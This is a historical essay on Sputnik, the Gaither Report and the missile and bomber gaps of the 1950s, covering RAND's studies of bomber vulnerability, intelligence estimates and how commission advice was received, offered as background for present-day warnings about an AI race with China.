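# Sputnik, the Gaither Report and commission warnings of a closing lead, from 1957 to the AI race with China

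## The terms and institutions behind both alarms

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Five weeks later a panel of outside experts gave President Dwight Eisenhower a secret report, known as the Gaither Report after the panel's first chairman. It warned that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy America's nuclear bombers on the ground, and proposed about $44 billion of new spending over five years, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion. For the next three years politicians and journalists argued about a "missile gap", an existing or expected Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production published the declassified report as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) and wrote in the foreword that the gap had "failed to materialize as expected". Since 2021 American commissions have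 issued similar warnings that China may overtake the United States in artificial intelligence. One has called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. People who doubt these warnings cite the missile gap, while those who believe them cite Sputnik and the American response to it.

### Striking first and striking back

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making sure the attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. In the 1950s that job fell mainly to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US Air Force command that held the long-range nuclear bombers and later the land-based missiles. In 1951, analysts at RAND, a California research institute under contract to the Air Force, began studying how SAC deterred an attack. They came to reject the natural assumption that it did so by being bigger and better than its Soviet counterpart.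 Their case is easiest to follow in RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956).

What deters, on their account, is the force that remains after the enemy has struck. Suppose one side has 1,000 bombers standing in the open, and a surprise attack leaves 12 per cent of them able to fly a mission. The other side has only 400, but keeps half of them under shelters that hold. The first side can hit back with 120 aircraft and the second with 200, though a count on the eve of war would have favoured the first by more than two to one. (The example is invented, apart from the 12 per cent, which comes from one of RAND's own calculations.)

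An exposed force also gives the other side a reason to attack. RAND wrote that an enemy facing a large but unprotected SAC "could win if and only if he struck first." If he waited, the bombers he could have destroyed on the ground could attack him. Strategists came to use "first-strike force" for one that is effective only if it attacks first, and "second-strike force" for one that can survive an attack and then retaliate. The same aircraft can belong to either, depending on where it is parked, what protects it and how fast its crew can get it into the air.

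Everyone could accept this reasoning and still disagree about what to buy. RAND wanted better warning, faster take-offs, spare airfields and shelters, and put the cost at roughly 5 per cent of what the government already planned to spend on SAC and its defence. It took no position on how many B-52 bombers the country needed, and said that just adding bombers or bases would not solve the problem at any feasible price. The introduction to *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay by the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter, in Air & Space Forces Magazine starts from the same premise, that a deterrent must absorb the first blow and still strike back. It concludes that American strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal", which would be much more expensive and does not follow from the premise.

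### Bombers on a few bases, and the missiles that threatened them

SAC had 29 bases in the United States in 1956 and planned to have 55 by 1962, so an attacker would have few targets to hit. RAND estimated that a one-megaton bomb would destroy unprotected bombers more than four nautical miles away, which meant one bomb could destroy every unprotected bomber at a base. To survive, the bombers had to take off before an attack arrived, which required enough warning and a quick response.

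RAND's team used maps to work through many possible attacks. In one, set in 1961, some 500 Soviet heavy bombers cross the Distant Early Warning line, a chain of radars in the far north, on average more than four hours before they reach their targets. About 120 get through the defences. If SAC reacts as fast as it did in 1956, 12 per cent of its aircraft leave ready for combat. Many more escape, but they are scattered and short of fuel, crews or bombs, and a second wave can catch them at whatever airfield they reach. RAND considered even this case too favourable to the defence, because the attackers could fly round the radar line. It estimated that by 1960 the Soviet "Bear", a long-range turboprop bomber, would have enough range to reach Omaha, where SAC had its headquarters, by way of Mexico.

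Missiles would cut the warning of an attack from hours to minutes. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could fly some 5,500 nautical miles, far enough to travel between the United States and the Soviet Union, and in the 1950s nobody could shoot one down. An intermediate-range ballistic missile (IRBM) had a much shorter range. The United States had to base its IRBMs in allied countries to reach the Soviet Union, and IRBMs fired from Soviet territory mainly threatened Europe and Asia, so the quarrel of 1957 to 1961 was about ICBMs. RAND, relying on Air Force intelligence, expected the Soviets to have ICBMs in series production by 1960 or 1961. It also expected the early ones to be inaccurate, with half of them probably landing five nautical miles or more from the aiming point, which is why it thought shelters would work.

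### How the agencies estimated a closed country

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) gave the president the US intelligence agencies' agreed written judgement on a question, such as how many bombers or missiles the Soviet Union had. In the 1950s a small CIA staff drafted each estimate, representatives of the armed services, the State Department and other agencies argued over the draft, and the Director of Central Intelligence issued the final version. An agency that could not accept a passage recorded its dissent.

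The word "agreed" could therefore mean rather little. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, points out that government directives of the time confined the CIA largely to economic and scientific matters and left military intelligence to the armed services. Each service was thus estimating Soviet forces whose strength affected its own share of the budget. One 1960 estimate contained three forecasts of the number of Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961. The Air Force expected about 200, the Army and Navy about 50, and the CIA a number in between. All three were too high, and the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large threat, was furthest out. Its officers may have sincerely believed their forecast, since a budget can shape what a person finds plausible.

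The deeper problem was that Western agencies had few facts about the Soviet missile programme. Soviet police watched foreigners closely and closed most of the country to them, and for most of the decade the agencies had no secret source with access to the programme. They questioned émigrés, as well as returnees who knew about German rocket scientists' postwar work for the Soviets, but what these people knew was mostly out of date. The agencies also tracked test flights by radar from Turkey and intercepted the missiles' in-flight signals. In 1953 the British sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a missile test centre, and Soviet fighters nearly shot it down. These methods could show that the Soviets had tested a missile and something of how it performed, but not how many missiles were ready for use. Bird and Bird say the ICBM forecasts rested on little more than a few flight tests and rough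 guesses at what Soviet factories could produce.

So an estimate often described what the Soviet Union could build if it chose to. *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's retrospective on its Soviet analysis, confirms that analysts spent virtually all their effort on capabilities and mostly relied on assumptions about Soviet strategy. The Gaither panel, which drew on these estimates, admitted on the tenth page of its report, well after the figures, that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities.

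### The bomber gap, 1955 to 1956

The United States had been through a smaller version of the missile gap only a year or two before. In 1955 American officers began warning that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range jet bombers, especially the type the West called the Bison. The usual story, told for example in an unsigned article on the site Weapons and Warfare, is that the scare began when the Soviets flew their few Bisons past the reviewing stand at a Moscow air show again and again, so that observers took them for a fleet. According to the article, SAC's leaders used the scare to call for more money. The source is weak, so these details are uncertain. Eisenhower's advisers worried about this kind of trick that same year. One of their recommendations, preserved in the State Department's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel*,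 was to "invent some new technique, for the discovery of hoaxes".

Aerial photography was the technique that worked. Eisenhower first sent the U-2, a high-flying CIA reconnaissance aircraft, over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, with orders that included counting Bisons. In the first weeks of flights, pilots photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and there were no Bisons at any of them, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War*. As the museum's account concedes, this did not show how many bombers Soviet factories were producing. But a large fleet had to be kept somewhere, and these bases were the likeliest places. *Metz, France*, an online account of the U-2 programme, reports that the White House used the evidence to refuse Air Force requests for extra B-52s.

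The evidence did not end the public argument because the government could not release it. In November 1956 the CIA began giving out new Bison figures without saying where they came from, and the dispute in Washington continued. The problem was worse with missiles. The U-2 photographed the Soviet test centres but not most of the places where ICBMs might be deployed. Showing that there were few ICBMs meant photographing nearly all of those places, which required satellites.

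RAND's 1956 report is dated less than two months after those first flights, and the model attack described above still includes some 500 Soviet heavy bombers. The high figure does limited damage to the study, because RAND had also modelled raids as small as 56 aircraft and judged that far fewer than 250 would be devastating. SAC's bases were soft however many bombers the Soviets built. The Air Force could check the weakness of its own bases with a map and a stopwatch, but the Soviet Union was a closed country, and for years nobody could check the size of its force. In the alarm that followed Sputnik, the two claims were made together, and the good evidence for the first made the second more credible.

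### Commissions and what becomes of their advice

A commission is a temporary or standing panel of outsiders that studies a question and recommends action but cannot order it. A president can have his staff set one up, and its report may then stay secret for years. Congress can also create one by law. Congressional leaders then usually choose most of the members, and the report is normally public. Eisenhower set up his own panels, while Congress created the commissions that have warned about Chinese AI.

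The model for the Gaither panel was the Technological Capabilities Panel of 1954 and 1955, or Killian Panel, led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council*, Eisenhower had mentioned to his science advisers some technical aspects of defence that he wanted explored, and they formed a panel in which more than forty scientists took part. On 17 March 1955 Killian and four colleagues briefed the National Security Council, the president's senior body for foreign and defence policy. Killian said that his panel claimed no superior judgement and knew that some of its advice would be hard to carry out.

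The Council "noted and discussed" the report and sent its recommendations to ten departments, agencies and committees, which had about two months to reply and estimate the cost of each proposal. Such advice is usually reviewed first by the officials who would have to pay for it or give something up for it. Some of it survives that review. The panel wanted the Council to recognise the Air Force's ICBM programme as "a nationally supported effort of highest priority", as the Air Force Historical Foundation quotes the report, and Eisenhower gave it that standing in September 1955.

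The Gaither panel had the same parent committee and some of the same people, including Robert Sprague, who took over as director when Gaither fell ill, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report. Its 26 recommendations circulated among the agencies in the same way. The State Department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting* adds that government agencies supplied the intelligence the panel used. Famous outsiders can weigh evidence afresh and make a president or a newspaper pay attention, but they seldom have evidence of their own. If the estimates were wrong, the panel would be wrong too, and its standing would make the error harder to correct.

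### Two kinds of window, and three terms from AI

Such warnings nearly always come with a date. A window of vulnerability is a limited period in which a rival could attack or coerce with advantage. A window of opportunity is a limited period in which one's own side has an advantage it expects to lose. The Killian Panel's timetable included both, and Killian later read the relevant passages back to Eisenhower (*Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President*). If Soviet bombs and bombers were ready before the United States had protected its own forces, the country would be in danger of surprise attack, perhaps as early as 1958. If the United States got ICBMs first, it would have an advantage until the Soviets had them too, but if the Soviets got them first, they might have the advantage. After that, the panel expected a period when neither side could win, because each would have enough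 weapons that could get through.

Killian told the president that neither of the periods he had described exactly fitted the present situation, though he thought the question more urgent than ever. Warnings about a window often continue after its date has passed or become vague. Fear of the first kind of window is a reason to protect what one has, as RAND proposed, while belief in the second is a reason to hurry or to stop the other side from catching up. People who write about China and AI use both arguments, often in the same document, though the technology one side might get first is now AI rather than a missile.

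Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary, and a forecast of AGI means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. An open-weight model is one that anyone, including people in a rival country, can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are publicly available.

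## What Sputnik showed and how Americans took it, August to December 1957

The R-7 rocket that carried Sputnik was the first Soviet ICBM, and the Soviets had announced the missile more than a month before the launch. In its *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957), which the newspaper Pravda printed on 27 August, the state news agency TASS claimed that a rocket had crossed "a huge distance" and come down in the intended region. TASS added that such rockets could reach any part of the globe, but it did not give the distance or the size of the region.

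The Soviet announcement of an ICBM got some attention in the West, though RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet rocketry, reports that it was largely ignored there. New Zealand's The Press reported it the next day in *Russia Claims New Weapon* (1957), and a congressional subcommittee asked the CIA for a briefing, at which the agency's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny the Soviet claim. But the announcement caused nothing like the alarm that followed Sputnik in October, even though an ICBM, unlike a small satellite, could threaten American cities.

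### The R-7's first summer

In The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered*, the historian Asif Siddiqi describes how far the R-7 was from being a usable weapon. The first one exploded in flight on 15 May. Another failed to leave the pad in three attempts in June, and a third lasted 33 seconds on 12 July. The rocket in the TASS announcement flew on 21 August. It covered 6,500 kilometres to the Kamchatka peninsula in the Soviet far east, but the container meant for the warhead disintegrated about 10 kilometres above the target. The next R-7 flew just as well on 7 September, but its container also broke up. The Soviets had not found a shape and materials for the container that would protect a warhead from the heat and pressure of hitting the air at several kilometres a second.

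Sputnik flew when it did partly because the R-7 could not yet deliver a warhead. Sergei Korolev, the rocket's chief designer, had been lobbying for a satellite since May 1954, as Siddiqi recounts in *Iskusstvennyy sputnik zemli* (2007). His engineers needed weeks or months to find out why the warhead containers had failed. A satellite did not have to survive reentry, so in the meantime Korolev could launch one in place of the warhead and keep testing the rest of the rocket. The military let him have a good missile for the purpose.

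The launch date was also partly the result of a mistake about American plans. The Soviet launch commission had settled on 7 October. Korolev then saw that John Hagen, who ran the American satellite project, was to give a paper called "A Satellite over the Planet" at a conference in Washington, and took it as a sign that the Americans would launch that week. The KGB found no evidence of this, but Korolev moved his launch forward to 4 October anyway. Hagen's first full test was not due until December.

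### What a 184-pound satellite proved

Sputnik was a 22-inch aluminium ball that weighed 184 pounds and sent out a radio beep as it circled the earth every 96 minutes. The satellite the Americans were planning weighed 21.5 pounds. When the National Security Council (1957) met on 10 October, Eisenhower mentioned that a senior Soviet academician had said someone in Washington must have put a decimal point in the wrong place, but nobody else at the meeting seemed to doubt the figure.

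The satellite's weight implied a powerful rocket. The R-7's engines produced nearly 400 tons of thrust, several times what American officials had first guessed. A satellite has to reach a higher speed than an ICBM warhead, so a rocket that can put a given load into orbit can carry a heavier one to another continent. The range and lifting power claimed in the August announcement were therefore real, and anybody with a radio receiver could confirm it.

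Sputnik did not show that the Soviets could hit a target or that a warhead could survive re-entry. Eisenhower made the first point at his press conference on 9 October, recorded in *The President's News Conference* (1957). He said the Soviets had fired objects a long way, but until one knew how accurately, one knew nothing about their use in war. He said of the claim that the August rocket had landed in its target area, "you can make target areas the size you please." Soviet engineers knew that their warheads could not yet survive re-entry, but American intelligence did not. The intelligence agencies concluded in CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957), dated 18 September, that two ICBMs had probably flown, but their only evidence on range and accuracy was Soviet statements and the length of the test range, about 3,500 nautical miles.

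A single launch was even weaker evidence of how many missiles the Soviets had built or deployed. The R-7 was poorly suited to a large force. Crews began fuelling the Sputnik rocket more than eighteen hours before launch. They were working more slowly than usual, but a missile that stands in the open for anything close to that long is at least as exposed as the SAC bombers that RAND worried about.

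The Soviet Union nonetheless had a real lead in experience with ballistic missiles. By September 1957 American intelligence knew of at least 275 Soviet ballistic missile tests since mid-1953. A panel of missile experts who reviewed the CIA's work after Sputnik thought that American experience was two to three years behind. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told the Council on 10 October that Soviet skill in long-range rocketry was even more advanced than his department had believed. It was reasonable to worry about this, but the public argument that followed quickly moved from missile tests to deployed missiles, although the tests did not show that the missiles had been deployed.

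### What Washington had expected

The launch surprised few people at the top of the government. CIA's *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955), an NIE from December of that year, said the Soviets could have a simple satellite by 1958. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957), an NIE dated 12 March, moved this up to 1957 and added that the Soviets would probably make a major effort to be first. The intelligence agencies were much less sure about the ICBM. They had "no direct evidence" that the Soviets were developing one, though they assumed so, and thought a first unit might have prototypes in 1960 or 1961.

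*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces how these judgements reached the president. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, briefed the National Security Council on Soviet satellite plans in January 1957, and in May he told Eisenhower about activity at a second missile test site, from which Sputnik was later launched. Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, recalled in a 2000 interview that the president had called a Soviet satellite "not anything I haven't been worrying about for three years or more." Goodpaster said Eisenhower was worried about what the satellite showed of the Soviet ability to attack with long-range missiles. He did not think the government had ever been caught by surprise, "even on Sputnik."

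Eisenhower was vaguer with the press. Asked on 9 October whether he had known a launch was imminent, he answered "Not imminent" and said that various people had told him the Soviets were working on a satellite, but that he was not sure anyone had told him officially. His first answer was fair, since no one had given him a date, but his doubt about having been told officially is hard to reconcile with the briefings.

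Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's own journal, count Sputnik as an intelligence success, but the evidence they present is mixed. In July 1957 Dulles wrote that information on the timing was "very sketchy", and as late as 30 September the CIA circulated a report that gave the impression that the satellite was still in testing. But Eloise Page, a CIA officer who collected scientific intelligence, later said that by May her unit knew the launch would come between 20 September and 4 October. She said the head of the missile division in the CIA's scientific office refused to circulate this because he did not believe anything the Soviets said. The earliest surviving report that Ryan and Keeley found with anything like those dates is from July. The minutes of 10 October record Dulles saying that the Soviets had been expected to be able to launch "any time after November 1957", which would have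 made Sputnik a month early.

The CIA's own reviewers were less generous, and one review found that the March estimate had rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. Another, from 1958, noted that the agency was proud of having said the Soviets *could* orbit a satellite in 1957 but had never predicted that they *would*. The forecast came true because Korolev was in a hurry and launched almost as soon as he could. If a rival is not in a hurry, an estimate of the earliest date he could manage will be too early, and an estimate of the most he could build will be too high. But Sputnik could only make analysts more confident in such estimates.

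### Why the United States had not tried to be first

The American satellite project began as a contribution to the International Geophysical Year, a programme of research by nearly 70 countries that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. In 1955 Eisenhower approved it on terms that made speed a low priority. He wanted the project to look peaceful, to give away no military technology and to take nothing from the ballistic missile programme. That autumn the administration chose the Naval Research Laboratory's Vanguard rocket over an Army rocket based on the existing Redstone missile. Vanguard could carry better instruments, but two of its stages still needed work and it would not be ready before 1958, while the Army's rocket could have been ready in 1957.

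The United States also secretly hoped to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit one day, and it needed other countries to accept that a satellite could pass over their territory without permission. An American scientific satellite was meant to set that precedent, but the Soviets set it first with Sputnik. NASA quotes Quarles telling Eisenhower on 8 October that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", after which the president asked about a reconnaissance satellite. Two days later Quarles told the Council that Sputnik had passed over practically every country in the world and that none had protested.

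Eisenhower had been warned that losing the satellite race would hurt American prestige. The National Archives' *Eisenhower Sputnik Conference Memo* quotes Wernher von Braun, who led the Army's rocket work, warning in 1954 that American prestige would suffer if another country launched a satellite first. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, a White House adviser, called the satellite effort "a race that we cannot afford to lose", and CIA officials made the same case several times. The policy paper that set up the American project stated that the first country to succeed would gain considerable prestige. Eisenhower gave this little weight. In May 1956, with the cost rising, he told the National Security Council that he had never been notably enthusiastic about the satellite but that the country could not back out. Approved spending rose from $22 million to $110 million, and at his press conference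 after Sputnik he insisted that nobody had asked for "one nickel" to speed up the project.

His decision did not harm the missile programme, and it got him the precedent he wanted, but he misjudged how people would interpret the result. Most of them saw a satellite as evidence about missiles, whatever its scientific purpose, and the government had kept the missile programme too secret to offer any evidence to the contrary.

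### Sputnik 2 and Vanguard

On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, again with an R-7 (SpaceDaily, *R-7 Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*). It carried a dog called Laika and weighed about 1,120 pounds, six times as much as the first, which settled any argument over whether a decimal point had been misplaced in the first satellite's reported weight. Sputnik 2 could not return safely to earth, so it was no better a test of re-entry than the first, but a rocket that could lift half a ton into orbit could plainly carry a nuclear warhead between continents.

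The United States tried to launch its own satellite on 6 December. The first Vanguard test vehicle with all three stages, carrying a satellite of about three pounds, rose a few feet from its pad in Florida, fell back and exploded. Newspapers reported the explosion the next day, including the Daily Herald, whose report appears in Nebraska Studies' *Reporting the Space Race*. Eight weeks earlier Alan Waterman, the director of the National Science Foundation, had told the Council that American openness was an important asset in the rivalry. That openness made the explosion known around the world, while the Soviet Union kept secret the R-7's failures between May and July and the breakup of two warhead containers. Newspaper readers comparing the two countries therefore knew of two Soviet successes and one American failure.

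The Army put up the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958, and Vanguard succeeded on 17 March.

### Who was frightened

The clearest evidence of alarm comes from Congress and the press. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had long argued that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, demanded a special session of Congress, a "missile czar" and an end to the ceiling on defence spending. When Eisenhower said that the American satellite would be better, Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, suggested that it might have "chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers." Representative William Minshall of Ohio, a Republican, accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". His fellow Republican Gerald Ford of Michigan warned that a thermonuclear warhead could now reach any spot on earth within minutes of launch, though no Soviet test had yet shown this. The physicist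 Edward Teller compared Sputnik to Pearl Harbor.

Many accounts say the whole country was alarmed. The Eisenhower Library's *Sputnik and Space Race* has Americans reacting "with a great deal of fear", and Ryan and Keeley write that Americans panicked, though nearly all the alarm they document comes from journalists and politicians. The political analyst Samuel Lubell, who studied public opinion about Sputnik, found no sign of panic or hysteria among ordinary people. Historians who follow him describe an elite panic that the press and politicians created and then attributed to the public. Eisenhower's poll ratings fell and later recovered, but they are a poor measure of fear of missiles because he had just sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation. Reporters asked him about Little Rock and Sputnik at the same press conference.

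The order of events fits the historians' account better than it fits a spontaneous mass panic, because people already had reason to fear the missile in August. The Soviet leadership did not expect an uproar. On 5 October Pravda's main headline was about preparing for winter, and the paper gave the satellite major front-page coverage only on 9 October, after several days of excitement in the West. This does not mean the public did not care. People can be seriously worried without being hysterical, and a beep they could pick up on their own radios was much better evidence than a TASS bulletin.

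The mood inside the government was calmer. At the Council on 10 October, General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned against becoming hysterical. Eisenhower told everyone who might have to face Congress or reporters to say that the country had a good plan and would stick to it. He had told the press on 9 October that the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", though he conceded that the power of the Soviet rocket was important. He could not explain why he was so calm, because part of the reason was U-2 photographs, which had persuaded him that the Soviets were not far ahead in developing ICBMs. In November Dulles advised him to disclose that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower refused.

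## What the Gaither Report argued and asked for

The Gaither Report began as a study of shelters. In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, the National Security Council was considering a federal programme to protect civilians from radioactive fallout and ordered several studies to help it decide. It gave one to a group of outsiders, the Security Resources Panel (1957), under the science advisers of the Office of Defense Mobilization, the White House agency that planned for wartime. The panel had to compare active defences, such as anti-aircraft missiles, with passive ones, such as shelters, and advise which would protect the most civilians for the money.

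The safety of American bombers was not part of that assignment. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986* (1986), Sprague, who directed the panel from September, explained how it was added. Gaither, who took the job in the middle of May, also chaired the board of RAND. Albert Wohlstetter briefed him and the other trustees on RAND's 1956 study of SAC and asked them to widen the inquiry. He reasoned that a SAC able to survive an attack would save more people than any shelter, because nobody would then attack. The April instruction, quoted in a January 1958 briefing note for the Council that the State Department later published, already covered both active and passive defences, although Sprague remembered the change as adding the active ones. The panel added deterrence, and its final report ranked shelters second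 to SAC.

The panel had been working for almost five months when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and its report does not mention the satellite. The panel would have made much the same case without Sputnik, though the Soviet missile tests in August presumably prompted its remark that the Soviets had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development."

### Who sat on the panel and how they worked

More than ninety people took part in the study. Sprague ran an electrical manufacturer, and his deputy, William Foster, was an executive of the chemical firm Olin-Mathieson. Their steering committee included Jerome Wiesner, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the heads of Williams College and the Brookings Institution, and members from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Airborne Instruments Laboratory, McKinsey and an electric utility. The committee's technical adviser came from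 RAND. A separate advisory panel had better-known members, including Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defence, John McCloy, the chairman of the Chase Manhattan Bank, and Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS. The roster in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's edition also lists staff from Boeing, Lockheed, Raytheon and Hughes Aircraft, two more people from RAND, two from the CIA and one from SAC.

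Some of these firms stood to gain from a bigger missile and radar programme. The panel's first proposed measure, keeping bombers on alert, would have earned them little, but the next two were better radars and anti-aircraft missiles for SAC's bases.

The panel's prior beliefs may have shaped its findings more than money did. Snead's history, *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report*, concludes that the findings rested as much on the members' preconceptions as on the evidence they examined. Paul Nitze, a former head of the State Department's policy planning staff, worked on the project. In 1954, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he had sent friends a memo that called a fixed ceiling on defence spending foolhardy and named 1958 and 1960 as especially dangerous years unless the government took drastic action. Three years later the panel put the start of its critical period at 1959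 or early 1960. It could have reached that date without Nitze's influence, since RAND's analysts also expected Soviet ICBMs at about that time, but it hardly started with an open mind.

The members decided early not to invent anything, so they read existing studies, questioned the people who had done them, and examined the assumptions behind the more important war games. Some had access to especially secret intelligence. The staff wrote 500 pages of background studies, which the panel never officially adopted, according to the Council's briefing note.

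This method left the best-known members dependent on the others. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that on 7 November Lovett called the report a very competent job whose conclusions had been forced on the members against their liking. McCloy, who was more careful, said that he had not been to SAC's headquarters and had to take the word of those who had, and that he still had reservations about the shelters.

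### From Soviet growth to exposed bombers

The panel began by writing that it had found nothing in Soviet policy since 1945 "to refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist". It took that conclusion as given and looked only for evidence against it. It then compared what each side could do, using intelligence agency estimates for the Soviet side.

The report next described the Soviet economy, which was more than a third as large as the American one and growing faster. The panel stressed what the Soviets chose to produce. In 1956 the United States made 58 times as many cars as the Soviet Union and about twice as much steel, but only half as many machine tools. The panel valued Soviet spending on the armed forces at roughly $40 billion a year and investment in heavy industry at $17 billion, which together about equaled American spending on the same two things. The Soviet Union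 matched this spending with a much smaller economy by holding down its people's living standards.

The panel thought the results spectacular. In 1946 the Soviets had no atomic bombs, no way to make the material for them and no jet engine production. By 1957, by the panel's estimate, they had 3,000 short-range jet bombers, 10,000 jet fighters, 250 to 300 new long-range submarines and enough material for at least 1,500 nuclear weapons. They had been producing missiles with a range of 700 nautical miles for at least a year and had successfully tested others that flew 950.

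The Gaither Report argued that bombers could easily get past American air defences by flying low or jamming the radars, and that civil defence offered "no significant protection". The country's safety therefore rested on deterrence, which meant the Strategic Air Command (SAC), whose aircraft could be destroyed on the ground. Gaither told Eisenhower on 4 November that the Soviets could already do this and that by 1959 SAC would be highly vulnerable to ICBMs (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of a Conference With the President*, 1957).

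SAC's bases were exposed whether the Soviet economy grew at 2 per cent a year or 7, as long as the Soviets had some bombers that could reach them. The panel needed the growth figures to show that the contest would be long and expensive and that the Soviets could afford it.

### Two projections

The panel wrote that Soviet output was growing "half again as fast" as American output. It forecast that even if the Soviet growth rate halved by 1980, Soviet output would by then be more than half of America's.

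Testing this requires an American growth rate, and the panel's budget appendix assumes 3.5 per cent a year from 1959 to 1963, with no interruptions. If that rate holds until 1980, a Soviet rate half again as fast is 5.25 per cent, and half of that is about 2.6 per cent. If the Soviet rate falls evenly from 5.25 to 2.6 per cent over the 23 years from 1957, it averages 3.9 per cent, only slightly above the American rate, and drops below the American rate in about 1972. By 1980, Soviet output would have risen from a third of American output to 37 per cent, or from 35 per cent to 39. The panel's "more than half" therefore does not follow. Even with no slowdown, Soviet output would rise from a third of American output to only 49 per cent.

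Changing the American rate does not make the claim correct, because the Soviet rate changes with it. To reach half by 1980 despite the slowdown, Soviet growth would have had to start at about 7 per cent, twice the American rate. Perhaps the panel's economists had a figure like that in mind and the drafter misreported it. As printed, the sentence is wrong on a point the panel cared about, since it was meant to convince readers that the Soviet threat would grow even if the Soviet economy did worse than expected.

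The forecast of military spending contains no such mistake. The panel wrote that if Soviet spending went on rising as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed constant, the Soviets might be spending double the American amount within a decade. If the two countries started level, Soviet spending would have to grow about 7 per cent a year. The panel stated both conditions, but constant American spending is an odd one to assume. If American output grew 3.5 per cent a year, it would be 41 per cent larger after ten years, and a flat budget would cut defence from 8.5 per cent of output to 6. If the United States kept defence at 8.5 per cent, the Soviets would be spending 1.4 times as much. Sprague recalled in 1986 that the panel had thought the country would find it hard to sustain more than about 8.5 or 9 per cent without an immediate threat, which is a reason to assume a steady share of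 output rather than a flat budget.

Doubling military spending in ten years would also have taken a growing share of the Soviet economy. On the panel's figures, that share was already about 27 per cent and would have reached about 32 per cent even if the economy kept growing at 5.25 per cent a year. The panel thought the Soviet Union could do this because of its "peculiar political structure".

Sprague still defended the work when an interviewer pointed out that the estimates of Soviet missiles and bombers had been far too high. He answered that the panel had mainly wanted to know the dollar value of the Soviet military effort, and that those figures were quite accurate. He may have been right about the figures, but the $40 billion also had to pay for 175 army divisions and thousands of fighters, so it did not show how many ICBMs the Soviets would have in 1959.

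### How few bombers could take off

The panel's best evidence came from SAC. Sprague recalled that the steering committee's first visit to SAC headquarters in Omaha went badly because General Curtis LeMay, who had commanded SAC for most of its existence, treated them like a Chamber of Commerce. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, arranged a second visit in mid-September for Sprague, Foster, Wiesner and one other member. This time LeMay showed them a large map of the United States that listed, beside each base, the number and type of its bombers and how long the base had taken to get them away in a recent exercise.

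After looking at the map for a few minutes, Sprague told LeMay he thought that if the first warning came when Soviet bombers crossed the radar line, not one SAC aircraft would leave the ground before the bombs fell.

LeMay confirmed the point on 6 November, at a lunch with Sprague and James Douglas, the secretary of the Air Force. Douglas believed that at least 168 bombers would survive a surprise attack. Sprague replied that what mattered was how many could set off for the Soviet Union fully crewed, fuelled and armed. He said bombers could escape to civilian airfields with skeleton crews and too little fuel, but they would have no weapons, because SAC kept the weapons at its own bases, where the attack would have destroyed them. Before Douglas could ask LeMay whether this was nonsense, LeMay said that Sprague was correct.

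Documents from the time support this part of the story well. The next day Sprague briefed Eisenhower privately, and the Office of the Historian's minutes record him referring to the "relatively small number" of SAC aircraft that could have taken off within the probable warning time. The Council's briefing note of January 1958 put the number of bombers on alert, armed and able to leave in time at 157, a tenth of the force. "Relatively small" is less dramatic than "not one", and SAC had improved since the exercise. The figures also describe a quiet period, when SAC was not on alert. Sprague's fear depended, too, on Soviet crews flying one-way missions, since their bombers might not have had the range to get home. Even so, the Air Force could observe for itself what was being measured, and nobody in the documents disputes the measurement.

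LeMay was not worried. According to Sprague, LeMay took him to a nearby room where machines were printing messages from SAC aircraft, some flying around the edge of the Soviet Union and some over it. LeMay said he would know from his own intelligence if the Soviets were massing their bombers, and would then destroy them before they took off. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay agreed that it was not, "but it's my policy."

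The evidence for this exchange is much weaker. Sprague described it 29 years later, and by his own account he and LeMay were alone. Wiesner remembered a milder version, in which LeMay said his job was to make it possible for the president to change his mind. Sprague's memory was unreliable on related matters. He recalled that within a week of the briefing a third of SAC's aircraft were in the air round the clock, but two months later only a tenth were even on alert. He also remembered the private briefing ending in total silence, but the minutes show that he answered a question from John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, and that Eisenhower thanked him.

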